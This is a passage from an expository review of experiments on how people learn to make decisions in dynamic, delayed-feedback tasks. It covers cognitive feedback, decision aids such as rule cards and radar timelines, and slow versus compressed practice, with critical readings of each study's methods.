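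Youmans and Stone also found that task information improved the estimates mainly by making people apply their rules more consistently and vary their estimates less, rather than by correcting the weights they used. The lens model equation captures only the gain in consistency, because a correlation ignores the spread of the estimates. For example, if a judge's income estimates are all twice as far from the average as the true incomes are, they still correlate perfectly with the true incomes.

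The gain in consistency suggests that people used the task information much like a recipe. Someone who has just read that one cue matters twice as much as another can apply that ratio to every case instead of weighing the cues again each time. This is useful, but it means the baseball experiments may have measured how well students predicted while they had the help. The students repeated their predictions after receiving the feedback, which doesn't test retention.

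### From judging to managing

Krotow (1992), in *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on the Performance of Intelligence Analysts*, tried cognitive feedback on 24 members of the US Navy who made such judgments for a living and had an average of five and a half years' experience in analysis. In 40 cases, they estimated the position of a ship suspected of smuggling drugs. The cues were the time since the last contact, the type and speed of the ship, the weather, and the distance to a Cuban naval exercise. The computer calculated the ship's true position by weighting the first three cues equally and adding a random error. The naval exercise had almost no influence.

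In a naval exercise, half the analysts could see only the ships' true positions. The other half could also call up cognitive feedback, which is information about how they were using the cues and how consistent they were. Krotow reports that cognitive feedback produced the most accurate estimates. It could help because an analyst who learns only where each ship was has no direct way of knowing that a dramatic piece of news was irrelevant.

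The experiment had only 12 people in each group, and its measure of position was crude. Krotow divided the sea into a grid of 36 squares and treated each square's number as a point on a single scale. Some neighbouring squares have numbers that are far apart, so an estimate that was nearly right on the map could count as a large error in the statistics.

The analysts' estimates had no effect on the ship, but people in dynamic decision tasks affect what they are trying to predict. Hsiao points out in *Exploration of Outcome Feedback for Dynamic Decision Making* that this changes what they can learn from results. A forecaster who predicts rain learns the next day whether the forecast was correct and what it should have been. A shopkeeper who ends up with 130 units in stock learns only what their own orders produced, not what the right order would have been three periods earlier or how well a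 better shopkeeper would have done.

Hsiao proposed an experiment with the beer game in which one group of players would see only its own results, a second would also see a benchmark result, and a third would see the benchmark decisions as well. Nobody can calculate the best possible decisions for most dynamic tasks, so the benchmarks would come from a good rule of thumb, presented to players as their best competitor. Hsiao offered only a design and hypotheses, so the proposal isn't evidence that benchmarks help. In Gonzalez's study, learners who watched a skilled player saw something like benchmark decisions, and they were the only group with a lasting advantage.

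In dynamic tasks, cognitive feedback has usually meant information about how the variables in the system affect each other. In the lens model, this is task information, the component that worked in the baseball experiments. It leaves out how the person makes decisions, which researchers can't compare with a correct answer because there isn't one.

The best-known comparison is Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's experiment with simulated software projects, *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*. Cognitive feedback led to better performance than feedforward, which led to better performance than results alone (outcome feedback). Software projects are a good test because the effects of decisions often appear much later. For example, a manager might respond to a late project by hiring programmers, who then need training from the people already working on it. Outcome feedback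 would show that the project had fallen further behind. Feedforward might be a rule against hiring near the end, while cognitive feedback might show how staff numbers, training and progress affect each other.

An earlier master's thesis, Goodwin's *Feedback in dynamic decision making* (1991), compared the same three kinds of help in a game based on a simulated software project, and cognitive feedback again worked better than the other two. Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid supervised the thesis, so it is weaker confirmation than a result from another laboratory would be.

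Hsiao notes that this was the only study in the field to have formally tested outcome feedback. Players in dynamic experiments always see their results, so researchers had mostly assumed that results alone teach little. In practice, the comparison is between people who get only their results and people who also get something else. The extra information helped in this task, but the ranking is based on how well people managed the projects and doesn't establish what they could do without the help.

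### An early lead in the oil industry

In *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment* (1995), Langley tested what happens when the help stops. He used the kind of simulated oil industry that he and Morecroft later used in the experiment with a causal map. The 64 participants, all postgraduate management students, played a group of independent oil producers. They decided each year how much new production capacity to approve, and tried to earn as much as possible over 25 simulated years. Each student played six rounds within two weeks, with the scenarios in random order from the second round onwards. Oil demand and the behaviour of other producers changed between rounds, but the underlying system stayed the same.

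All four groups saw their results, and three had extra help during the first three rounds. One had a simplified diagram of causes and effects, where players could click on a variable to see what would change it, and a list of tips on where to look for explanations. Another had help with decisions, including a graph linking profitability to sensible growth in capacity and a table of recommended investments at different oil prices. A third had both kinds of help. Langley calls all of this cognitive feedback, although the recommended investments are closer to feedforward.

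The three groups with help earned more than the results-only group in the first three rounds. After Langley took the help away, those three groups levelled off or slipped, while the results-only group kept improving. By the sixth round the groups differed little. The players who had used the decision rules did worse than before, while those who had used the diagram did about as well on average. But the share of diagram users who beat a computer benchmark fell from 56% in the third and fourth rounds to 35% in the sixth.

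Langley did find a lasting difference in what he calls productivity, which is performance divided by the time spent on a round. The group with both kinds of help had the highest productivity in every round except the third.

| Help in rounds 1 to 3 | Average minutes, round 1 | Average minutes, round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 95.4 | 20.1 |
| Diagram | 58.3 | 25.3 |
| Decision rules | 123.0 | 18.6 |
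| Both | 43.5 | 11.7 |

The times make it doubtful that the help caused this. All four groups became much quicker. The group with both kinds of help was already the quickest in the first round, and the group with the diagram finished slower than the group with no help. Some people may have worked faster than others. The students also played unsupervised, and one took 16 hours and 10 minutes to finish the first round, presumably with long breaks. That player accounts for about 15 minutes of the first round's 80-minute average.

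There is stronger evidence that the early lead disappeared, but this result may understate what cognitive feedback can do. Players spent an average of 7.2 minutes on the extra screens in the first round but only 1.4 by the third, and some never opened them. Players also wrote down their strategy before playing and evaluated their results afterwards. This resembles a process-oriented debriefing, a structured review of how results came about, and it may have helped the results-only group catch up. Langley's statistics also appear to treat all 384 rounds as separate observations, although each player contributed six, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

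### Graphs, tables and running totals

Balzer and colleagues found that how feedback was displayed hardly mattered when students predicted baseball results. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002), in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, found that it did matter in a dynamic task, where participants managed an inventory at different levels of complexity and saw their results in either a graph or a table. They suspected that people in earlier experiments had done badly partly because they had to read their results from tables.

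People with graphs performed better, but people with tables showed stronger evidence of learning. Both groups took about the same time to respond. A graph shows at a glance that stock has been falling for four weeks, while someone reading a table has to work this out, and that work may help them learn. But people with tables also had more room to improve because they performed worse, so their stronger learning doesn't necessarily mean they would overtake the people with graphs.

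Participants also recorded the reasons for their decisions. They knew what made the task complicated but couldn't cope with the complexity in either format. Atkins and colleagues concluded that the display should fit the mental work the task demands. Someone who needs to compare stock with orders on the way should see both together, but they will still have to combine the two, which beer game players did wrong.

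An accurate display can also be hard to use when deciding what to do. Neth, Khemlani and Gray showed this in *Feedback Design for the Control of a Dynamic Multitasking System* with a game called Tardast, which is modelled on keeping plates spinning. Six bars shrink steadily, and the player can raise only one at a time by holding down a button. The final score is the average state of all the bars over a five-minute round, weighted by each bar's importance.

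The original game showed players this running average throughout. Players are trying to maximise it, but it responds less and less as the round goes on. Suppose the state has averaged 50 over 99 readings and the player then raises it to 80. The average rises only to 50.3. If the state has instead fallen to 30 and the player raises it to 40, the average keeps falling because 40 is still below it, so the improvement looks like a mistake.

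Neth and colleagues gave some of their 24 students this running average and the others a score for the current state of the bars. Everyone played two blocks of five rounds and saw their overall average after each round. Students with the current score averaged 339.9 in the first block and 413.1 in the second, compared with 232.2 and 337.5 for those with the running average. A program that chose bars at random scored 231, so students with the running average did no better than chance in the first block. A program that followed a simple order of priority scored 429, close to what students with the current score achieved in the second block.

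The students with the current score also spent more of their time looking at it, 15.6% against 9.1%. Neth and colleagues argue that people need one kind of feedback to judge how well they did and another to decide what to do next. The difference was large for such a small change, but they didn't test whether the students could still play well without the display.

Showing people the current state helps more when it changes soon after a decision. In Tardast, a bar starts to rise as soon as the player presses the button. In the flooded shop, where deliveries took three periods, the current stock was a poor guide. Cumulative profit would have been no better, because it mixes in the results of even older decisions. The shopkeeper needs to see the stock and the supply line together, so that an order appears at once as goods on the way.

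### What can people learn before the result is known?

A researcher needs past cases with known results to calculate Re, G and C in the lens model, or to measure how strongly each cue is related to the result. Calculating Rs requires only the judge's estimates and the cues. So while results are still outstanding, the easiest part of cognitive feedback to supply is information about the judge, which did little or nothing by itself in the experiments with baseball and incomes.

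Feedback on how someone makes decisions can be available long before the results are. Krotow followed a rule of at least ten cases for each cue, so a task with four cues needs at least 40. Suppose a manager approves two projects a week on the basis of four cues, and each project takes a year to succeed or fail. After 20 weeks, someone can work out from the manager's 40 decisions how much weight the manager gives each cue, and how consistently. The last of the 40 results won't arrive until week 72, by which time the manager will have approved about a hundred more projects.

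Early results can also be misleading. Two years after examining a group of cancer patients, a doctor knows the survival times only of those who died within two years. A formula based only on the patients who died shows which features distinguish very early deaths from slightly later ones, and may be wrong about patients who live for decades. Statistical methods can account for the patients who are still alive, but a doctor learning from memory has no such correction.

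One alternative is to take task information from older cases whose results are already known, as long as the cues still predict results in the same way. Another is to train people on simulated tasks, as Krotow did with the ships. The experimenter wrote the equations and so knows the right weights, but they apply to the real task only as far as the simulation resembles it. A third is to replace the missing result with something available sooner, such as an expert panel's judgment. G then measures agreement with the experts, and a learner who matches them perfectly also copies their errors.

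Group members can also learn from seeing how each of them makes judgments. Sengupta and Te'eni (1993), in *Cognitive Feedback in GDSS*, studied this kind of feedback in computer-supported groups as a way to improve people's control over their decisions and bring members' judgments closer together. Members don't need to know the true result, because they can compare the weight each of them gives to each factor. The comparison can reveal disagreements about weights that people would otherwise attribute to the facts of the case. But members can agree and still be wrong. If a team of purchasing managers all ignored the supply line, comparing weights wouldn't reveal the mistake.

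Inconsistency is easier to deal with while the results are unknown, because a formula can remove it. Someone could fit the second formula to the doctor's past estimates and use its predictions in place of new ones, a method researchers call bootstrapping. The formula applies the doctor's own weights the same way every time, so Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.72, without anyone knowing how long a single patient lived. The predictions lose whatever the doctor noticed that the formula leaves out, but even the doctor with a C of 0.3 would only have reached 0.63. Bootstrapping improves the estimates, but the doctor may be no more consistent than before.

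## Do decision aids teach, or do they help only while in use?

A *decision aid* is a rule, display or program that supports people while they are deciding. It may teach them nothing, just as a formula that replaces a doctor's estimates may teach the doctor nothing. The only way to tell whether people have learned from an aid is to take it away, as with the card for beer-game players.

### Three aids for the flooded shop

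Aids differ in how much of the work they leave to the person. For example, two periods after the flood, the shopkeeper who ignores goods on the way has 60 units on the shelf and a target of 100, and has already placed two orders of 30. Without help, the shopkeeper will order another 30.

A display could show a shopkeeper that 60 units are on the way, when the normal number is 20. This corrects the habit of forgetting the supply line, which Sterman's ordering rule represents as a low value of b. The shopkeeper still has to see that the 40 extra units will cover the 40-unit shortfall. After using the display for a while, the shopkeeper could learn how orders turn into deliveries and start keeping count without it, or could learn only to look at the screen.

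A calculator could show where each choice would lead. If the shopkeeper enters an order of 30, the screen shows a stock of 120 three periods later, and if they enter 10, it shows 100. The calculator adds up the flows, a task people do badly. It also avoids the delay, because the shopkeeper can try ten orders in a minute and see the result of each. But the results depend on the calculator's model, so if it assumes that deliveries take three periods and the supplier now takes five, the shopkeeper will learn the wrong lesson.

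A rule could give the shopkeeper the answer, which is to order 10. It sets how much of the gap to close, how much of the supply line to count and how much stock should normally be on the way. The shopkeeper has the least to do and may learn the least, although someone who follows a good rule for long enough may come to remember it.

There is little evidence on calculators. Gonzalez and colleagues considered a program that predicts a battle and recommends actions to the commander, but thought expert advice more practical. In a 1987 experiment by Kleinmuntz and Thomas, described in Hsiao and Richardson's review, people who could see calculated probabilities while making their decisions took longer but performed better. In other simulations in the review, strategies that needed more information and calculation were not always the best.

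### A rule card for a simulated economy

Displays and rules have been tested more closely in STRATEGEM-2, a computer game simulating an economy that Sterman used in 1989. Players run the industries that make *capital*, the machinery and buildings that all industries need, including the players' own. The game covers 70 years in two-year steps, and at each step players decide how much capital to order for their own industries. Other industries order 450 units a step at first. The players' industries can produce 500, and a tenth of that capacity wears out every step, so ordering 50 replaces the wear and keeps total orders equal to capacity. In year four the other industries' orders rise to 500 and stay there. Capacity then has to grow to about 560 to fill those orders and replace its own wear.

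The player's orders join the same queue as everyone else's. Suppose demand has just reached 550 and capacity is 500. The player orders 100 units, 50 for wear and 50 for the shortfall. At the next step the shortfall has grown to about 155, including the player's own extra order of 50. A player who concludes from this that they ordered too little will order still more, and will later have far too much capacity.

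Players lost track of their unfilled orders, or supply line, even though the game board showed them. Other researchers suspected that the board was hard to read. In 1990 Richardson and Rohrbaugh added the current depreciation and shortfall to the screen, but only half the players improved, and the other half did worse. In 2000 Howie and colleagues put all the information on a single screen, and scores rose. But when they tested players on how the game worked, the players' knowledge was far from complete before and after playing. The better screen seems to have helped people play without teaching them much about the economy.

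Bois, in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, a condensed version of a 2002 dissertation, used the screen by Howie and colleagues and added two kinds of help. One was a card with a rule that Richardson and Rohrbaugh had devised:

order = 2 × depreciation + ½ × shortfall − own unfilled orders

In the example above, where the player ordered 100, the card gives 100 + 25 − 50 = 75. When demand exceeds capacity, the card's sum matches Sterman's ordering rule with a at 0.5 and b at 1, the values used by the shopkeeper who never overshot. The card doubles depreciation to cover both one step's wear and the orders that should always be on the way.

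The other form of help was a rewritten on-screen tutorial that explained the parts of the game and the idea of balance, tested players as they went and told them whether they were right. Bois randomly assigned 150 student volunteers to four groups, which had either the original instructions or the new tutorial, with or without the card. Everyone played a practice game, took a knowledge test, asked questions and then played two scored games. The score is the average mismatch between capacity and demand, so lower is better.

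Scores varied widely, and three players scored over 10,000 in both games. Bois dropped the 12 people who had scored above 4,000 in either game, which left 138, and compared the logarithms of the scores. He also classed 70 players as motivated because they strongly agreed, after the game, with the statement "I did my best in performing during this experiment". The F-ratios below compare the differences between groups with the variation within them, and a value above about 4 is statistically significant by the usual standard.

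| Score | New tutorial | Rule card | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 3.11 | 3.31 | 11.07 |
| Second game | 2.11 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| Average of both games | 4.13 | 5.05 | 10.93 |
| Average, motivated players only | 4.80 | 7.02 | |
| Average, other players only | 0.44 | 0.25 | |

The tutorial and the card each improved the average score by a small but reliable amount. Judging by the F-ratios, the tutorial accounted for about 3% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors, the card for about 4%, and motivation for about 8%. Bois also compared the four groups on one variable at a time, to check that random assignment had balanced them, and found no reliable differences. These variables included the game scores, so the benefit seems reliable only when the analysis allows for motivation.

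Bois concludes that weak motivation can hide the effect of a decision aid. That is plausible, since a rule card can't help players who don't bother with the sum, and including them in the average understates what the card does for the rest. But he measured motivation by how strongly players agreed with a statement that they had done their best, which is a weak basis for the claim. He chose that statement after the other questions in his survey had failed to predict anything. Players rated it after seeing their scores, so some may have strongly agreed because they had done well. The "unmotivated" players gave an average answer of about 3.7 out of 5, so most of them probably agreed too, only less strongly. As with the battle tips, a reliable effect in only one of two groups does not establish that the effect differs between them.

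Bois saw some people discard the card and others give up on the sums partway, though some followed it to the end. A player who followed the rule exactly could have scored 67, and Sterman's benchmark was 19. The typical score, with or without help, was about 550.

The card also contained a mistake. Bois meant players to count a negative final order as zero, but the printed card applied this to a negative shortfall instead. Suppose capacity is 700 and demand is 600, including 50 of the player's own orders. The intended rule gives an order of 140 − 50 − 50 = 40. The printed rule gives 140 + 0 − 50 = 90, which is more than the 70 units that wear out, so a player who followed it would keep the surplus capacity. The card therefore helped players who had too little capacity but did not help once they had too much, and a correct rule may have helped more than the card did.

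### When the aid gets in the way

STRATEGEM-2 does not advance until the player decides, so players can look at a card for as long as they like. In a task that keeps running, using an aid takes time away from the task. Lerch and Harter tested two remedies for this in *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*. The first was to free some of people's attention so that they could better monitor the system's key variables. The second was to support control by using feedback, feedforward or both to help people think of possible actions, weigh them and choose one. Because some kinds of support made performance worse, Lerch and Harter concluded that designing a useful aid for such tasks requires detailed knowledge of how people think while doing them, and may be very difficult.

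A decision aid can do harm even when people hardly look at it, as an experiment with a simulated warship shows. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015), 62 students in Quebec watched aircraft on a radar screen, classified each one as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and shot them down. Each student played 16 four-minute scenarios, each with 27 aircraft.

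One group had only the radar and its controls. A second also had a timeline, on which each aircraft moved towards a red line marking when it would hit the ship. A third had a table that listed every change in an aircraft's behaviour, so students didn't have to spot the changes on a crowded radar. Both aids are displays in the sense used in the flooded shop example, because they show things that are hard to see or remember. In half the scenarios the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the student answered questions, and the aircraft kept moving. The experimenters made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during the break or just before or after it, so any loss in performance came from the break in concentration rather than from missing an attack.

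| After an interruption | No aid | Timeline | Table of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Seconds until first action | 2.15 | 2.95 | 2.57 |
| Moves of the eyes between screen areas, first 3 seconds | 2.67 | 2.01 | 1.85 |
| Share of first 3 seconds spent looking at the aid | – | 6.3% | 3.9% |

Students with either aid took longer to resume work after an interruption. Those without an aid were making decisions at their old speed within 40 seconds, while the others still seemed slower, though that difference was marginal. The timeline also made students worse at the main job. They shot down hostile aircraft later, when these were closer to the ship, whether or not they had been interrupted. Students with the table of changes also tended to do worse, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

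The time students spent looking at the aids is too short to explain this. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the extra panel still takes up attention because the student has to keep deciding whether to look at it. They also suggest that overloaded students narrowed their gaze to the centre of the radar. Students without an aid spread their attention more widely and looked mostly at the edge of the radar, which the researchers think let them take in the radar and the aircraft details together.

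In earlier experiments with the same simulation, both aids improved people's awareness of the situation, as their designers had intended. An aid can therefore improve awareness and still make performance on the whole task worse. The students were novices, though, and in an earlier study people benefited from the timeline only once they had more experience. Hodgetts and colleagues looked for a similar improvement over the session and found no sign that the groups with aids were catching up. They proposed hiding the aids during recovery from an interruption, putting the most important changes at the top of the table, and building the information into the radar.

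### What happens when the aid goes away

Neither of these experiments tested what people could do after they stopped using the aid. Hodgetts and colleagues left the aids on the screen throughout. Bois let players keep the card for both scored games and gave them the knowledge test before they received it, so that test can't show what the card taught them either. None of the experiments on displays or calculators took the aid away and measured again. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but this evidence can't show whether anybody learned from the aids.

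One such test of decision rules used Langley's oil industry game. Players who had the rules took an early lead but lost it once the rules were removed, though they did not do clearly worse than players who had never had them.

Nearly all the experiments in Hsiao and Richardson's review that gave people decision rules found better performance, but it remained doubtful whether those people understood the task any better. One experiment, by Maxwell in 1995, found that decision rules improved performance more than training people in the task's causes and effects did. The review suggests that people may be able to perform better without understanding more, or that they may learn something written questions don't capture.

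Learning from an aid matters when the aid is missing, or when the system changes and somebody has to notice that the rule no longer fits. If the shopkeeper can always keep the rule on the counter, and deliveries always take three periods, the shop will do well even if the shopkeeper never understands the rule. Hsiao and Richardson cite simulations from 1981 in which people performed only about as well as fixed rules that received no feedback on results. A fixed rule is hard to beat in such a task.

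### Does an aid crowd out learning?

People who think decision aids help only while in use argue that learning takes effort. Without an aid, a shopkeeper has to remember what is on order, predict the stock for a certain day, and compare the prediction with the actual stock when the day comes. An aid that does this work also removes the practice, so a shopkeeper who has followed an ordering rule for a month has had no practice in tracking deliveries.

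Some experiments support this. Atkins and colleagues found stronger signs of learning among people who had to read their results from tables, although they performed worse than people with graphs. In a transport task with only four variables, Sanderson (1989) asked people to give their decisions more precisely, to one decimal place, so that they would have to work out how the variables were related. This helped a little. Sanderson also argued that keeping past decisions and results on display could stop people from learning how a task works, because the record may suggest the wrong pattern. In the flooded shop, for instance, the record would make orders seem to have no effect. But Hsiao and Richardson call the evidence for Sanderson's argument mixed.

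The crowding-out argument also assumes that people can learn the task by themselves, which delay often prevents. Players of the beer game who get no help spend much of their practice ordering too much. If people learn by remembering decisions that worked, as Gonzalez's theory holds, following a good rule could give them better decisions to remember than they would find alone. In her experiment, people who watched a replay of an expert did keep their advantage, but they saw the replay between their own attempts and had to decide without it, whereas someone with a rule card never has to recall anything.

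Another reply is that people can learn from an aid that shows its reasons. A shopkeeper who reads only "order 10" learns only the number. If the screen shows that 40 units are missing and 40 extra are on the way, leaving only the usual 10 to replace sales, the shopkeeper can see where the number comes from and could work out the next one. Bois's card did this in part. It set out the sum in three labelled lines, the last of which was an adjustment for earlier orders that players had not yet received. But it gave no reason for doubling the depreciation, so a player could have followed it for 35 decisions without finding out that some orders should always be on the way.

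Experiments on delays give this reply some support. According to Hsiao and Richardson, Brehmer found in 1995 that telling people beforehand that there would be a delay did not help them. Berry and Broadbent (1988) and Wang (1994) told people about the delays and explained how they worked, and those people performed better and knew more about the task. These studies used different tasks and gave all of the help before people acted, so they are only indirect evidence about an aid that gives its reasons at the moment of decision.

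*The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a review of ways to get patients with pneumonia from drips onto tablets, describes a French study of computer reminders for doctors. Lesprit and colleagues compared electronic prompts to review a prescription with the same prompts followed by advice and teaching from a specialist in infectious diseases. Doctors changed significantly more prescriptions when the specialist was involved. The explanations may have persuaded them, or they may have deferred to a colleague. The prompts were still in place when the researchers counted the changes, so the study doesn't show whether the doctors would have done as well without them.

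Reminders can also lose their effect. *The effectiveness of guideline implementation strategies in the dental setting* reports a study in which computer alerts about patients with complex medical conditions made clinicians follow the guidelines more closely for the first six months, but the improvement did not last. If the alerts continued, the clinicians may have stopped heeding them, as some of Bois's players stopped using the card.

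The trial *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare* comes nearest to claiming that doctors learned from their reminders. Its 15 physicians, all at one health centre, received reminders about some patients and not others. The paper suggests that the physicians may have applied what they learned from the reminders to the other patients, which would have made the reminders look less effective than they were. But the researchers presumed this learning without measuring it. They could have tested it by switching off all the reminders and checking whether the physicians' decisions stayed the same.

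## Is it better to practise slowly, or to compress years into minutes?

A decision aid changes what people see or know while they decide. A trainer can also change only the timing of a task, in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Compressing time* means running a simulation faster than the real system, so that results that would take months arrive in minutes. *Slowing the pace* means giving people longer to think about each decision.

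Suppose the flooded shop orders once a week and each delivery takes three weeks. In a simulator where a week lasts ten seconds, the delivery arrives after 30 seconds, and an hour of practice covers almost seven years. The shopkeeper sees the results of far more orders, and can still remember placing an order when the goods arrive.

Compression only lets the learner get through more sequences of choices in an hour. It doesn't make it easier to tell which order caused which delivery, because the shopkeeper still places two more orders before the first one arrives. The number of possible sequences, Rahmandad's 243, depends on how many choices fall within the delay, so it is the same whether those choices take five months or five minutes.

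If a simulated week lasts 30 seconds instead, the shopkeeper has time to add up the goods already on the way before ordering, and to match each delivery with its order. But an hour then covers little more than two years, and a delivery takes a minute and a half to arrive. When the clock runs by itself, a trainer who shortens the wait for results also shortens the time to think.

The conflict is milder when the simulator waits for the player, as STRATEGEM-2 does. Seventy simulated years can pass in one sitting while the player thinks for as long as they like about each decision. But longer thinking leaves time for fewer rounds.

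Gonzalez recommends both slow practice and compressed time in her chapter on training with games. She says games can "compress time and space", which lets people experience events they would rarely meet in real life. But she recommends that people who will have to work under time pressure start at a slow pace. She lists late results and time pressure as separate difficulties, and the experiments on slow practice are mostly about time pressure.

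### Four slow rounds against twelve fast ones

People use the same limited working memory to perform a task and to learn from it. Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere (1999), in *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload*, therefore expected that people in a hurry would have little of it left for learning, and would do better if they started slowly.

Their task began as a model of mail sorting at the United States Postal Service. The realistic version took too long to learn, so they turned it into a water plant that people could learn in about an hour. Water flows into a network of tanks at times the player doesn't know, and the player has to pump it through before a series of deadlines. Only five pumps can run at once, so emptying one tank leaves another waiting. The clock keeps running while the player decides.

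The 33 participants each spent 48 minutes a day on the task for three days.

| Group | Each of days 1 and 2 | Day 3 | Rounds before day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout | 6 rounds of 8 minutes | 6 rounds of 8 minutes | 12 |
| Slow, then fast | 2 rounds of 24 minutes | 6 rounds of 8 minutes | 4 |

On the first day the two groups left about the same amount of water unpumped, although the slow group had three times as long to deal with the same events. The slow group then improved faster. On the third day, when everyone played at the fast pace, it did better than the group that had practised at that pace throughout. The difference in improvement was statistically reliable.

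Nearly all of the advantage came from people who scored below the group's average on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that uses visual puzzles. Low scorers who practised at the fast pace hardly improved over the three days, yet early on they did better than the low scorers who practised slowly. A trainer who compared the two schedules during practice would therefore have chosen the wrong one. High scorers did better than low scorers throughout, and pace made little difference to them.

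To assess what people had learned, Lerch and colleagues also compared each decision with a textbook scheduling rule, which is to pump the tank with the least slack. Slack depends on how much time is left and how much water is in the tank. A decision scored 1 if it followed the rule and 0 if it chose the tank with the most slack. If three tanks had slacks of 2, 5 and 10 minutes, choosing the middle one would score 1 − (5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or about 0.63.

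People followed the rule less closely as they gained experience, and the slow group moved away from it most. But the low scorers in the fast group, who learned the least, followed it more closely over time. Lerch and colleagues concluded that good learners stop applying a general rule and start remembering which decisions worked in which situations.

However, every round contained exactly the same events. A player who had learned that a certain tank always fills up late in the round could beat the rule without understanding the plant any better. Slow practice clearly helped people handle this scenario at a faster pace, but nobody tested them on a different scenario.

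In 2004, Gonzalez published a study with the same design and number of participants. Gonzalez and Brunstein later summarised it for people who train emergency staff, and advised them not to begin practice at the hurried pace of the real job.

### A slow clock with extra work

Slow practice might help because events happen slowly, or because people have attention to spare. To separate these explanations, Gonzalez's *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making* (2005) compared three groups at the water plant. One practised slowly and one fast, on the same schedules as before. The third practised slowly while also watching gauges and warning lights, and changing radio frequencies whenever they heard their call sign. On the third day, all 51 students ran the plant at the fast pace with no extra tasks.

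Only the students who had practised slowly without extra tasks improved reliably between practice and the test, and Gonzalez found that their improvement differed reliably from that of the other two groups. The students with extra tasks had the same slow clock and the same four practice rounds, but improved no more than the fast group. A slow clock therefore seems to help only if people can use the time to think about what they are doing.

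The gains were small. Averaged over all three groups, students pumped 84% of the water in time during practice and 88% on the test day. A program that switched pumps on at random, without leaving any idle, pumped 83%. After two days of practice and about an hour of instruction, the students were still much closer to random play than to a perfect score.

The "low" reasoning scores were also low only compared with those of other students in the experiment. The average was 53.6 out of 60 and the lowest was 45, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would find the test hard.

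The study may not independently confirm the earlier one. Its statistics imply 19 people in the slow group and 14 in the fast group, a total of 33, as in the earlier study, and both studies used the same schedule. Gonzalez calls the 2004 study different but related. If the two studies shared participants, the new evidence comes mainly from the 18 students with extra work. In another experiment on complex problem solving, a second task made no difference to how well people reached their targets or how much they learned about the system.

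### More time and more practice, but the same approach

Time to think doesn't necessarily lead people to a better strategy. In *Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment*, Kerstholt (1994) asked 40 students to look after a simulated runner whose fitness sometimes began to fall. Half the falls were false alarms, and the runner recovered without help. The others had one of three causes, each with its own treatment. Students could pay for information about the runner's symptoms before choosing a treatment, or try treatments and see whether the runner recovered.

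Kerstholt had simulated both approaches 5,000 times under each set of conditions, and trying treatments always earned more. The students could have discovered this for themselves. Half practised for 30 minutes with a running total of their money, and half for 15 minutes without one. Some had 25 seconds before an untreated runner collapsed, while others had 8.3 seconds.

Neither the extra practice nor the extra time changed the students' approach. In every condition, they treated the runner without first asking about symptoms in about half of the cases. Students with more practice finished with an average of 97 guilders, compared with 84 for the others, because they asked about more informative symptoms and worked faster. Everyone started with 100 guilders, so the average student lost money in both groups.

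Practice may also have protected students from time pressure. When they had to hurry, only students with little practice got worse at combining symptoms into a diagnosis, but this difference was just marginally reliable. Students who practised longer also got better feedback, so Kerstholt's experiment can't show whether the extra practice or the better feedback helped.

The better approach worked because the runner's fitness began to rise soon after the right treatment. But a shopkeeper who tries an order and watches the shelf will see no result for three weeks, and will probably order more. When results are late, more time or practice may just make people better at an approach that doesn't suit the delay.

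### Time to think when results are late

Two experiments gave people extra thinking time in a task with delays. In *Scuba Diving Simulator* (Dalkıran, 2006), a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, people controlled a simulated diver's depth by adjusting the diver's air. In some versions the adjustment took time to work, in others the depth reading was out of date, and one version had both delays. The clock ran continuously.

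The speed of the game affected most measures of performance during play, but we can't tell from this whether slow practice prepared people for a faster game. Both kinds of delay made performance worse, though the harm shrank with practice. Experienced divers did no better than people who had never dived.

Dalkıran then gave a pause button to seven people playing the version with both delays, while six played the same version without it. The button made no significant difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The players also may not have known when to pause, because someone who has forgotten that their last adjustment is still taking effect has no obvious reason to stop and think.

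Größler, Rouwette and Vennix, in *Unconscious Processing of Information in Dynamic Decision-Making*, compressed time much further. Students managed a herd of deer on the Kaibab Plateau in Arizona for 50 simulated years in about ten minutes. Each year they decided how many deer to remove. If they removed too few, the herd grew until it had eaten too much of its food, and then collapsed. The collapse could come many decisions after the mistake.

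One group started immediately. Another had three minutes to think about the task before the first run, and a third spent three minutes solving Sudoku puzzles, because some psychologists believe that people make complex decisions better after a distraction. Everyone played twice. The score was the average herd size divided by how much the herd fluctuated, so a large, stable herd scored well. The analysis covered 102 students.

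| Before the first run | Students | Score, run 1 | Score, run 2 | Herds that collapsed, run 1 | Knowledge test (0–12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 41 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 37% | 8.6 |
| Three minutes to think | 30 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 33% | 7.5 |
| Three minutes of Sudoku | 31 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 23% | 7.8 |

The differences in score were no larger than chance would produce. The students who started immediately knew the most about the task afterwards, but Größler and colleagues suggest that they had less time to forget the instructions. The published article, *Non-Conscious vs. Deliberate Dynamic Decision-Making* (2016), adds that three minutes may have been too short to matter in a game with 50 decisions. The students who were given extra time had it before they had seen the herd respond to anything, so they had little to think about.

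The students didn't learn much from compressed time either. After a hundred simulated years, they still didn't know how to avoid a collapse of the deer herd. They kept an average of 9,433 deer in the first run and 11,505 in the second, although the plateau could support about 32,000 without large swings. The herd also fluctuated more in the second run, so the overall score didn't improve reliably.

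Telling people to think may work better than just giving them time. *Conscious versus Unconscious Processing in Dynamic Decision Making Tasks* reports that people instructed to think consciously did better in the more complex of two dynamic tasks.

### The case for many fast repetitions

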